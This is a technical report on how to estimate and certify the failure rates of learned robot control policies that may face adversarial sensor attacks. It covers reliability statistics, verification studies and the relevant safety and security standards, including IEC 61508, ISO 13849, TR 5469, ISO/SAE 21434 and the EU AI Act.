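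The tester should train new adversaries against the complete system, including any filter, detector and fallback, after its design is final. The Walker2d and Hopper results justify using at least two learning algorithms, each with several random starts, alongside gradient attacks designed with full knowledge of the system. The adversaries should be trained to cause a fall or a collision, since lost reward is a poor measure of danger. The tester should judge the system by the worst result found, and keep searching until extra effort no longer produces a worse one.

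Testing a defense method requires several training runs because the same method can produce both strong and weak policies. The median result of 17 runs describes the method, but half the policies may be weaker than the median. A manufacturer usually copies one trained network to every robot, so the copied network needs its own full test, as does any retrained version.

Tests should limit the error added to each sensor's readings in physical units, rather than with an ε on rescaled data, and base that limit on the sensor's measured errors in use and on what an attacker could do to it. They should also cover smaller errors, because training at one strength may not protect against another, and larger ones, to find out where the defence fails and whether the robot fails gracefully.

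Testers should then run the defended and undefended policies without an attacker, under the same natural disturbances, such as wet floors, worn parts, heavy loads, dirty lenses and changes in lighting. If the defended policy does worse, the defense may not be worth having, since the robot will meet these conditions far more often than it will meet an attacker.

Finally, testers should repeat the attacks and disturbances on the real robot and report the numbers of trials and failures. Twenty trials can reveal a large improvement, as they did for the G1 humanoid on slopes and stairs, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate. After selective adversarial training, the G1 failed two of 20 slope trials, so its true failure rate there could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

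## Estimating a failure rate when someone may be trying to cause failures

Twenty trials were enough to show that one Unitree G1 policy climbed stairs better than another. Deploying a robot near people also requires an upper limit on how often it will fail dangerously, which takes far more testing to establish. The usual methods for estimating that limit assume that the robot encounters situations at random, which is false when an attacker influences them.

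### Failures per hour and per demand

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the right unit for a failure rate depends on what the system does. Failures per hour suit a system that is always in control, such as a walking policy. Failures per demand suit a safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as an emergency stop. If a robot needs its emergency stop once every 100 hours, and the stop fails on one demand in 1,000, the robot has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

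Failures can also cluster at certain moments. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest stating the reliability requirement per flight. For a robot that falls only on stairs, a rate per staircase is more useful than a rate per hour. A robot that falls on one staircase in 1,000 will fall about every 100 days if it climbs ten a day, but about every 83 years if it climbs one a month.

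The policy is the same in both cases, but the operational profile is different. An operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations that a system will meet in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use it to define the probability λ that an image classifier gets its next input wrong:

$$\lambda=\int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

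*Op(x)* is the probability density of input *x*, and *I(x)* is 1 if that input causes an error and 0 if it doesn't. The formula also works for a robot if *x* describes a whole situation, including the floor, the load and the starting position. A very rare situation adds almost nothing to λ, even if the robot always fails in it.

### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a policy fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent draws from the operational profile. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, because a policy with a higher failure probability would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests:

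$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from rounding −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The exact limit is 13.9% after 20 failure-free trials and 5.8% after 50, close to the 15% and 6% that the shortcut gives.

For a robot in continuous use, the chance of no failure in *T* hours at a constant rate λ is *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>, so the upper limit on λ after *T* failure-free hours is about 3/*T*. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. One robot running continuously would need 342 years, and a thousand would need 125 days. Boston Dynamics' test fleet, at 2,000 hours a week, would need about 29 years.

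A good policy can still fail this test. If its true rate is one failure per 10 million hours, ten times better than required, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million hours. After one failure, the total test time needed to support the same claim rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. A thousand robots in one warehouse can collect three million hours in four months, but those hours may be correlated because they all come from the same site.

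Engineers have known about this limit for decades. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

This observer would therefore give the program an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. To give it an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

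In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

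One dangerous failure per million hours is a much easier target than those in the aviation examples, and a large fleet could test it. But the robots would have to run in realistic conditions, with people or convincing substitutes nearby, before anyone knew they were safe.

Fixing faults as testing reveals them does not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command-and-control program. Its total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The ratio rose because the common faults appear first, leaving rare ones that take longer to find and improve reliability less when fixed. A fix can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular concern for neural networks, because retraining one to cope with one kind of floor can change how it behaves on every other kind.

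### Using what is known before the test

A Bayesian calculation can reduce the testing needed by including earlier evidence. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the prior, and an engineer can rarely justify a complete prior.

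Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial prior. The engineer might say, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *g*." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable result. Zhao and colleagues prove that this prior contains only two possible failure rates. After *T* hours without a failure, those rates are *g* and the limit *L* that the engineer wants to show, and the confidence that the true rate is below *L* is at least

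$$\frac{\theta e^{-gT}}{\theta e^{-gT}+(1-\theta)e^{-LT}}$$

where θ is the prior confidence. The table applies this formula to a robot with *L* at one failure per million hours and *g* at one per 10 million.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most *g* | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence in *L* |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

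*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce vehicle testing to a feasible amount. The bottom row shows the risk in this, since an engineer who starts with 95% confidence needs no testing and the whole claim depends on where that confidence came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. These could include a robot's speed limiter, but not a large neural network that controls its walking.

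Suppose the engineer starts with 90% confidence and assumes that no robot can do better than one failure per billion hours. A single failure during the test raises the required testing from 830,000 hours to about 7.7 million, more than the 4.7 million needed without any prior. This happens because the least favourable prior now puts the engineer's 90% on the rate of one per billion hours, where a failure during the test would be very unlikely, so observing one is strong evidence against the engineer's original belief.

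The method can also go wrong if the records are too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by stopping a car unnecessarily or by not stopping it when it should. If the log records failures but not their type, even a conservative analysis can be dangerously optimistic. Better logging does not fully solve this, because when the monitor stops the car and nothing happens, someone still has to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative inference to tests that may not be independent.

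A company can also deploy a few robots first and add more as failure-free hours accumulate. This limits the harm while the evidence is weak, but the first people to work near the robots still bear some of the risk.

### Simulations that look for failures

In simulation, the number of test hours is rarely a constraint. Figure trained its balancing network in more than 200,000 parallel simulations. Running that many at real-time speed would produce three million hours of walking in 15 hours. The resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulated robot, and how well it predicts the real robot's failure rate would depend on how closely the simulator matches the real robot.

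Testers can save more time by focusing on dangerous situations. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does this for robot arms that pick and place objects. It varies eight conditions, including friction, the object's mass and shape, and the number of obstacles, and concentrates its samples near the boundary between success and failure. It has zero tolerance for collisions but treats running out of time as a loss of performance.

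To turn such a search into a failure rate, testers have to correct for having looked in the dangerous places. If they draw situations from a distribution *q* instead of the operational profile, each failure needs a weight:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}I(x_j)\,\frac{Op(x_j)}{q(x_j)}$$

Suppose a robot carries a heavy load over a wet floor in one trip out of 10,000, and falls on 10% of those trips. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million simulated trips to produce 100 such falls. If half the simulated trips have a heavy load and a wet floor, 2,000 trips are enough. Each fall is given a weight of 1/5,000, which produces the correct estimate of one fall per 100,000 trips.

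The same correction gives almost no weight to the failures that a learned adversary finds. If a harmful sequence of pushes would occur by chance once in a trillion attempts, its weight is close to zero. The resulting estimate correctly measures how often the robot will fall by accident, but not how often it will fall when someone is trying to topple it.

### Verifying parts and adding them up

Zhao, Huang and colleagues estimate λ by dividing the possible inputs into small cells:

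$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

where *Op* with subscript *i* is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λ with subscript *i* is the probability of an error there. The second number comes from testing many slightly altered inputs within the cell, so it measures robustness to small changes.

The weighting can raise or lower the estimate. In a simple two-dimensional example, the average error across cells was 0.30%, but the weighted estimate was 0.49%, because errors were most common where inputs were most common. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, weighting reduced the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%.

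The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The two-dimensional example had 62,500 cells. Dividing each of the 341 numbers that ANYmal's policy receives into ten ranges would give 10³⁴¹ cells. Because of this growth, the researchers compressed the data for images and examined only the most probable cells.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) developed this method further and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. Training against adversarial examples made the underwater vehicle's image classifier more reliable. For the ground vehicle, the same kind of training cut a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81. Such a drop can make a network less reliable in ordinary use even if it resists small input changes better.

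Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, estimated the probability that a small wheeled robot, steered around obstacles by a reinforcement-learning policy, would finish without crashing. They grouped the robot's states by distance from the nearest obstacle and built a model from how often it moved between groups, or crashed, in 300 sampled runs. This probability fell as they added more random noise to the sensors. The model assigns zero probability to any event that never occurs in the sample, so 300 runs can miss a rare route to a crash.

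### The underwater-robot study

In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined the operational profile with proofs about a robot's motion. Their robot was a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning to steer into a docking cage. They measured reliability as the probability of a crash per docking attempt, with the starting state drawn at random.

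The researchers first divided the possible starting states into parts. Each part covers a range of positions, because the robot's sensors do not report its true position exactly. For each part, a program calculated the robot's reachable set. If that set never touched the cage walls, the program counted the part as safe. They then added up the parts that were not:

$$\Pr(\text{crash})=\sum_{i=1}^{m}G(C_i)\left[1-\Pr(\text{safe}\mid C_i)\right]$$

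*G* is the weight the operational profile gives to part *C*ᵢ. The paper calls the sum "reliability", but it is a probability of failure, so lower is better.

For example, suppose the robot starts straight in front of the cage 70% of the time, at an angle 25% of the time and close to a wall 5% of the time. If the program verifies only the first two starting positions, it counts the third as a failure and estimates a 5% crash probability. The true figure could be lower, because a reachable set that touches the wall shows only that the program could not rule out a crash.

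This caution was a serious practical problem with POLAR, an existing program for calculating reachable sets, because errors built up so quickly that almost every starting range looked unsafe. Dong and colleagues changed how POLAR handled the network's individual units, which gave tighter ranges and cut the average computing time from 129 seconds to 6.7.

The researchers collected data in a real water tank and assessed 500 starting states. Their method estimated low reliability, lower than ordinary random simulation did. They attribute the low reliability to the policy's training, which rewarded fast, efficient docking and left out safety. The estimates of reliability and of the operational profile both settled as they added starting states.

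The researchers studied unsafe cases in a virtual environment built from real data. They ran the real robot only from starting points that the program had verified as safe, so they did not test the predicted failures on it. Those runs support the proofs of safety but do not measure the robot's real crash rate.

The number of starting states also limits the claim. Even if the program had verified all 500 and they were independent draws from the profile, the 3/*n* rule would allow a crash probability of up to 0.6%, or about one docking in 167. The proof removes uncertainty only within the sampled parts.

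The method also needs a complete model of how the robot and its surroundings move. That is feasible for a slow vehicle in a tank, but a model for a walking robot would have to include every foot contact on every kind of floor. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that calculating reachable sets for larger systems remains difficult.

### When the attacker chooses the situation

All these methods weight failures by how often the situation occurs. An attacker can replace those weights. If *A* is the set of situations the attacker can create, the failure probability in an attack is

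$$\lambda_{\text{attack}}=\max_{i\in A}\lambda_i$$

Suppose a robot always falls in a situation that arises by chance once in a billion trials. Testers would need about three billion failure-free trials to show that such a situation is no more common than that. But an attacker who can create the situation can make the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues' learned adversary did this to a simulated robot that had survived every random push.

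Zhao, Huang and colleagues' method assumes that the data are a random sample from the operational profile and that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. An attacker would break both assumptions. If one input in a million causes an error in some cell, the method gives that cell an error probability of one in a million, but an attacker would choose that one input.

The underwater-robot method is stronger here because it checks every state within a part. If its ranges include every error that an attacker could add at each step, its proof that a part is safe also holds during an attack. An attack would still invalidate the weights, however. In the docking example, the 5% risk would no longer apply if an attacker could push the robot close to the wall, because the proof does not cover that situation.

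One response is to include attacks in the operational profile as another kind of event. Take an invented robot that fails dangerously once in 10 million hours by chance. Someone attacks it once in 100,000 hours, and half the attacks succeed. Its total rate of dangerous failures is

$$10^{-7}+10^{-5}\times0.5=5.1\times10^{-6}\text{ per hour}$$

Attacks cause 50 times as many dangerous failures as chance does. A thousand such robots running continuously would have about 45 dangerous failures a year, fewer than one of which would happen by chance. Making the robot ten times more reliable in ordinary use would cut the total by less than 2%, while halving the attackers' success rate would cut it by almost half.

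Showing that the natural failure rate is one failure per 10 million hours would take 30 million failure-free hours. To bring the total down to one failure per million hours, the maker would need no more than 9% of attacks to succeed, and 32 attacked trials without a failure would support that claim. But those trials would have to represent the attacks people attempt, and the estimate would still depend on the attack frequency, which is an invented number. The next table changes only the attack frequency.

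| Average time between attacks on one robot | Total dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 50.1 |
| 100,000 hours | 5.1 |
| 1 million hours | 0.6 |
| 10 million hours | 0.15 |

If the target is one failure per million hours, the robot's failure rate is either 50 times too high or comfortably within the target, depending on a number that no robot test can measure.

### Can an attack have a probability?

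Some people object to assigning attacks a probability because attackers react to what a company does. An attacker may choose a weakness because the company has ignored it, whereas rain does not become more likely when the company stops testing on wet floors. Suppose that 80% of attacks target a robot's tilt sensor and 20% target its camera. A perfect defence of the tilt sensor would stop 80% of attacks if those frequencies stayed fixed, but none if the attackers all switched to the camera.

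Attacks can also suddenly become more frequent. Once somebody publishes a working method, many people can use it the next day, so ten years with few attacks may be weak evidence that the next year will have few.

Attacks on different robots are also not independent. For a fleet of a thousand, one attack per 100,000 robot-hours could mean about 88 separate incidents a year, or one campaign about every 11 years that hits every robot at once. The average is the same, but in the second case the fleet has about a 42% chance of getting through a decade without an incident and might then have 500 dangerous failures in a day.

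The main reply is that a probability can express a degree of belief and does not need a long series of identical trials. Littlewood and Strigini take this view of software failures, but they insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific basis. A company that refuses to estimate how often attacks will occur still has to decide how much to spend on preventing them, and that decision implies a rough estimate. Some attacks are also common enough that we can count them, as records of interference with satellite navigation show.

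Both sides are partly right, because an estimate of attack frequency can be a reasonable input to a decision but is weaker evidence than a failure rate measured in testing. The difference is easy to miss because the 3/*n* rule also produces a number for attacks. If a thousand robots run for a year and nobody reports an attack, the rule gives an upper limit of about one attack per 2.9 million hours. That limit assumes that the company would have recognized an attack and that next year's attackers will behave like last year's. Neither assumption has much support for attacks on a robot's observations.

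### Estimating, rating or assuming the attack

Frequency estimates work best for common, indiscriminate attacks on widely used equipment. An operator of outdoor drones could estimate the frequency of satellite interference from local records and update the figure each month. No comparable records exist for a tailored attack on a walking policy, so the estimate should be a range, which may span several powers of ten.

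Analysts can rate an attack's feasibility instead of estimating its frequency. They judge how much time, skill, equipment and access the attack would take, and call it, for example, easy or hard. These ratings help decide what to fix first, but they can't be added to a numerical failure rate, such as one failure per 10 million hours. They also don't show how often an attack will happen, since an easy attack may never happen because nobody has a reason to try it, while a determined attacker may be willing to spend months on a hard one.

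The other option is to assume that the attack happens, whatever the attacker's motives, and limit the harm. The claim is then "if the tilt reading is wrong by up to 3° in the worst possible way, the robot still does not fall on anyone." Engineers can support this claim with a certificate, with trials under attack, or with measures that work even if the robot falls, such as a low speed or a minimum distance from people.

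Dong, Huang and colleagues prefer estimating what proportion of inputs are bad to relying on worst cases, since every practical application accepts some risk. They regard proof against every bad input as "neither necessary nor realistically achievable". Their argument is good when inputs arrive by chance, but it fails when an attacker can find the bad ones, because a smaller proportion may only make the search longer.

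An engineer who assumes an attack will happen still has to make some judgements of likelihood. No robot is safe from someone who fully controls its motors, so the engineer has to choose which attacks to assume. Including a 3° error but not a 30° one is partly a judgement about what attackers can and will do. Stating that judgement as a physical limit helps, because others can question the limit and sometimes check it with sensors.

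Assuming the attack is therefore the best basis for a safety claim about a walking policy, with frequency estimates as a check on how much the answer matters. The maker can calculate how often attacks would have to occur to break the target:

$$\text{break-even attack rate}=\frac{\text{target rate}-\text{natural rate}}{\text{probability that an attack succeeds}}$$

For the invented robot, with a target of one dangerous failure per million hours, the break-even rate is one attack per 556,000 hours, or about 16 a year across a thousand robots. If a defended version survived 50 independent attacked trials without a failure, the upper limit on the attackers' success rate would be 5.8%, and the break-even rate would rise to about 136 attacks a year for the fleet. A buyer may be able to judge whether 136 attacks a year is plausible even without being able to predict the number. But the 5.8% applies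 only to attacks like those in the trials, and a stronger adversary who succeeded every time could reduce the break-even rate to about eight a year.

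## What safety and security standards require

A target such as one dangerous failure per million hours normally comes from a functional-safety standard, which covers safety systems that depend on electronics and software. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they often have legal weight. In the EU, for example, authorities presume that a machine built to an officially listed standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers.

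### Targets for safety functions

The general standard is IEC 61508, which several industries have adapted. The current edition of its software part dates from April 2010 (IEC, 2010). *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), explains that anyone who claims compliance must follow Parts 1 to 4, while Parts 5 to 7 contain guidance.

The standard sets targets for safety functions, which put or keep a machine in a safe state when a particular hazard arises, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone opens a gate. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

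| SIL | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

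The per-demand figures apply to functions needed less than once a year, and the hourly figures apply to all others. An emergency stop that a robot needs every 100 hours therefore has an hourly target, as does a function that works continuously.

Engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) by comparing the risk without the safety function to the risk they will accept. If a hazard arises once a year and the company will accept one resulting accident in 200 years, the function may fail on at most one demand in 200, which is SIL 2. If an attacker created the hazard every week, an accident would happen about every four years, even though the function was as reliable as before.

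Machine builders can instead use ISO 13849-1, whose fourth edition (2023) is covered in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025). The standard has five performance levels, a to e, which together run from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, according to *Determining the Performance Level to EN ISO 13849-1* (boxic24, 2026). Level d covers the same range of hourly failure rates as SIL 2, and level e the same range as SIL 3.

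The builder also has to define each function precisely. According to *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, the details to specify include the event that triggers the function, the reaction that makes the machine safe and the required performance level.

### Design faults and learned software

Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the standards apply their probability targets only to random hardware faults and treat all software faults as systematic. Engineers calculate hardware reliability from the rates at which parts such as relays and circuit boards fail at random. A systematic failure, as IEC 61508 uses the term, has a definite cause, such as a design fault, and recurs until someone changes the design, the manufacturing or the way people use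 the machine. A SIL 2 certificate for a controller therefore does not normally mean that anyone has measured how often its software fails.

For software, a higher SIL instead means stricter rules for development. At every level, IEC 61508 highly recommends certified programming tools and a strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many mistakes. At SIL 3 and 4, it also highly recommends systematic checks of error-prone parts of the language. The idea is that careful enough development leaves an acceptably low risk of failure.

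These rules do not suit a neural network, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Lundteigen interprets the 2010 edition as not permitting AI, and gives four properties that would be hard to achieve:

- a correct specification, because an AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data
- freedom from design faults, because reviewers cannot check a trained network as they would check ordinary code
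- simplicity, because the network's workings are not transparent
- predictable behaviour, because incomplete training can lead to unexpected actions

The standard's table of software techniques marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, which is narrower than a general ban on AI. That entry is under review for the next edition, which The 61508 Association expects in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists the close of voting, on 13 November 2026, as the draft's latest stage.

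### An altered observation is not a broken part

Suppose ANYmal's tilt reading is wrong by 3° and the robot falls. If a cracked connection in the inertial sensor caused the error, it is a hardware failure, which functional-safety standards deal with through failure rates, self-tests and duplicate hardware.

Suppose a robot slips on a wet floor and its state estimator misjudges the tilt. Every part works as designed, and the policy gives the output that its training produced for that reading, so the danger comes from the limits of the design. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard under the term "safety of the intended functionality". Such hazards arise when a specification is incomplete or when sensors and algorithms do not perform well enough. A robot maker can borrow the standard's methods, but its scope does not include robots.

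If an intruder wrote the false reading, again no part has failed, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. For a car, the security standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers this case instead. A different team may therefore analyse it, even though the policy receives the same numbers as on the wet floor and makes the same mistake.

The safety and security analyses can both miss the same weakness. The safety team may conclude that natural errors will almost never follow the harmful pattern. The security team may conclude that an attacker who can write to the robot's memory could command its motors anyway. Both conclusions may be reasonable, but neither team then tests how the policy responds to the worst 3° error.

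Writing a requirement for the policy helps prevent this. If the specification includes "the robot must stay upright with tilt errors of up to 3°, whatever their cause", a fall within that limit violates the specification, and engineers must correct the design or protect people in some other way.

### Guidance on AI in safety functions

ISO and IEC address learned safety functions in TR 5469, a technical report that provides information but sets no requirements. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report acknowledges that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid its use.

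It gives an example of how to classify AI by its role in a safety system. The table adds a robot example for each role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system and able to make decisions automatically | A policy that must prevent the robot from falling on someone |
| A2 | Part of the safety system but unable to make such decisions | A network that helps to diagnose a faulty sensor |
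| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps engineers to write or test its code |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A walking policy whose stumbles trigger a separate protective system |
| D | Isolated, with no effect on the safety function | A speech network that runs separately |

A second scale, the technology class, describes how well engineers can assure the AI. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods, such as additional testing, to fill the gaps. For Class III, there was no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough when the report came out. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

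The same walking policy can be at level C on one robot and A1 on another. It is at level C if a fence keeps people too far away for the robot to fall on them, because the fence provides the protection. It is at level A1 if people work beside the robot and only the policy keeps it from falling on them, because the policy is then performing a safety function. For levels A to C, the scheme covers only AI that has finished learning before use, so it excludes a policy that keeps learning during use.

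TR 5469 also discusses two kinds of malicious input. The first makes software malfunction, for example by overflowing its memory, and ordinary security standards apply to it. The second makes a neural network calculate a wrong answer while the software runs normally, and the report says that existing standards and best practices for non-AI systems "are not sufficient" for it.

It advises developers to work out how an attack would affect safety before choosing a defence, taking into account the sensors and any processing before the network. They should also consider who might attack and who might be hurt. If the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers, it may sometimes be appropriate to leave out protection. That exception would rarely apply to a robot in a shared workplace, where an attack by one person could injure another.

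The report describes adversarial training and methods that clean up inputs, and warns that some of these defences have failed. For defences that transform images before they reach the network, it recommends testing with attacks that work across many transformations. Pan and colleagues used the same approach to make their patch work under changes in lighting and angle. This is close to recommending an adaptive attack, but the report does not give a minimum attack strength or a pass mark.

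A planned series, TS 22440, would turn parts of this guidance into requirements. Part 1, described in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, is meant to be used with functional-safety standards. Part 3 contains worked examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists 11 April 2026 as the deadline for comments on the Part 3 committee draft. The proposal in BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems* covers attacks only through "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety.

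### Robots that have to balance

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. The revision made the functional-safety requirements more explicit and added cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety. The standard does not provide a method for showing that a learned walking policy is safe.

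The usual protection for a robot arm is to cut the power and apply the brakes, but this can make a standing humanoid fall. ISO has therefore been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, including legged robots.

Suppose a humanoid must sit down whenever someone comes within 2 metres, and this function needs performance level d. A conventional scanner can detect the person and a certified computer can give the command, but a learned policy may have to control the robot as it sits. If so, the policy is part of the safety function at usage level A1, so certifying the scanner and computer is not enough. The maker could keep the policy out of the safety function by adding a mechanical support that prevents a fall, or by keeping people farther away than the robot can reach when it falls.

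### Road vehicles and autonomous products

ISO 26262 (2018) adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It rates a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. These ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. For random hardware failures, the target is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and below 10⁻⁷ at levels B and C. Like IEC 61508, it sets development rules for software instead of a failure-rate target.

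Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated how many of the standard's verification and testing methods would still apply to a learned component in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four levels.

| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
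|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the network | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the network | 26% | 97% |

Salay and Czarnecki focused on supervised learning. Their standard example is recognizing pedestrians, and nobody can completely define what a pedestrian looks like. A walking policy is easier to specify, because "stay upright on these floors with these sensor errors" covers an unlimited number of cases. It is therefore closer to the second row, where engineers can still use nearly all the tests but few of the ways of inspecting the design. Shi and colleagues showed that those tests can still miss a weakness that a learned adversary would find.

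ISO 26262 rates how easily a driver can prevent harm, which makes little sense when there is no driver. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose rating the vehicle's ability to switch to a fallback in time. They distinguish the ability claimed for the design from the ability shown in a particular situation. For example, a car designed to pull over may have nowhere to do so if the hard shoulder is blocked. They would require the maker to report the conditions, the number of trials and a lower confidence limit on the success rate.

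This distinction would also suit a walking robot whose fallback is to sit down. Sitting may be safe on level ground, but not halfway down a staircase or when the robot's tilt reading is false. However, the proposal is not part of ISO 26262, and half of its authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives further guidance on AI in road vehicles and draws on TR 5469, according to BSI. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires the maker to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The standard does not prescribe methods or set a single acceptable failure rate for all products, so the maker must choose and justify its own measures. The safety case can therefore include evidence from learned adversaries, but a weak argument can pass if the assessor does not notice what is missing.

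### How security standards rate attacks

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) requires vehicle makers to identify threats, rate the harm each could cause and judge how feasible the attack is. It has four feasibility ratings, and an annex gives an example points system for assigning them, in which more points mean a harder attack. A total of 13 or less is rated high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

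The next table applies this system to two attacks on robots. The judgements behind the points are only illustrative.

| Factor | Printed patch placed in view | False tilt readings written in software |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
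| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 11 | 21 |
| Feasibility | High | Low |

The rating can change without any change to the robot. If someone published a working program for the tilt attack, a moderately skilled person might need only a day and no confidential information to carry it out. The total would then fall to 7, which counts as high feasibility. The maker therefore has to keep the analysis up to date after selling the robot.

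The team combines the feasibility of an attack with the severity of the harm to set a risk value, which helps it decide what to fix. Safety and security teams can use the same judgement of how badly a fall or collision would injure someone. ISO 26262 requires the organization to maintain effective communication between its safety and cybersecurity staff.

For industrial equipment, the IEC 62443 series defines four security levels by the kind of attacker they protect against. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means. Levels 3 and 4 cover attackers with sophisticated methods and specialist skills, with more resources and stronger motivation at level 4. The requirements include identifying users and protecting the integrity of messages. They would address flaws like those that let outsiders take over the Unitree G1, but not attacks that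 use a printed patch in view of a working camera.

IEC 61508 connects safety and security only weakly. The 2010 edition recommends a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis finds that malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. The draft in Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* refers readers to IEC TR 63069 for guidance on coordinating safety and security.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the most direct legal requirement on adversarial inputs. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the maker must include measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, but the Article sets no minimum accuracy or maximum success rate for attacks.

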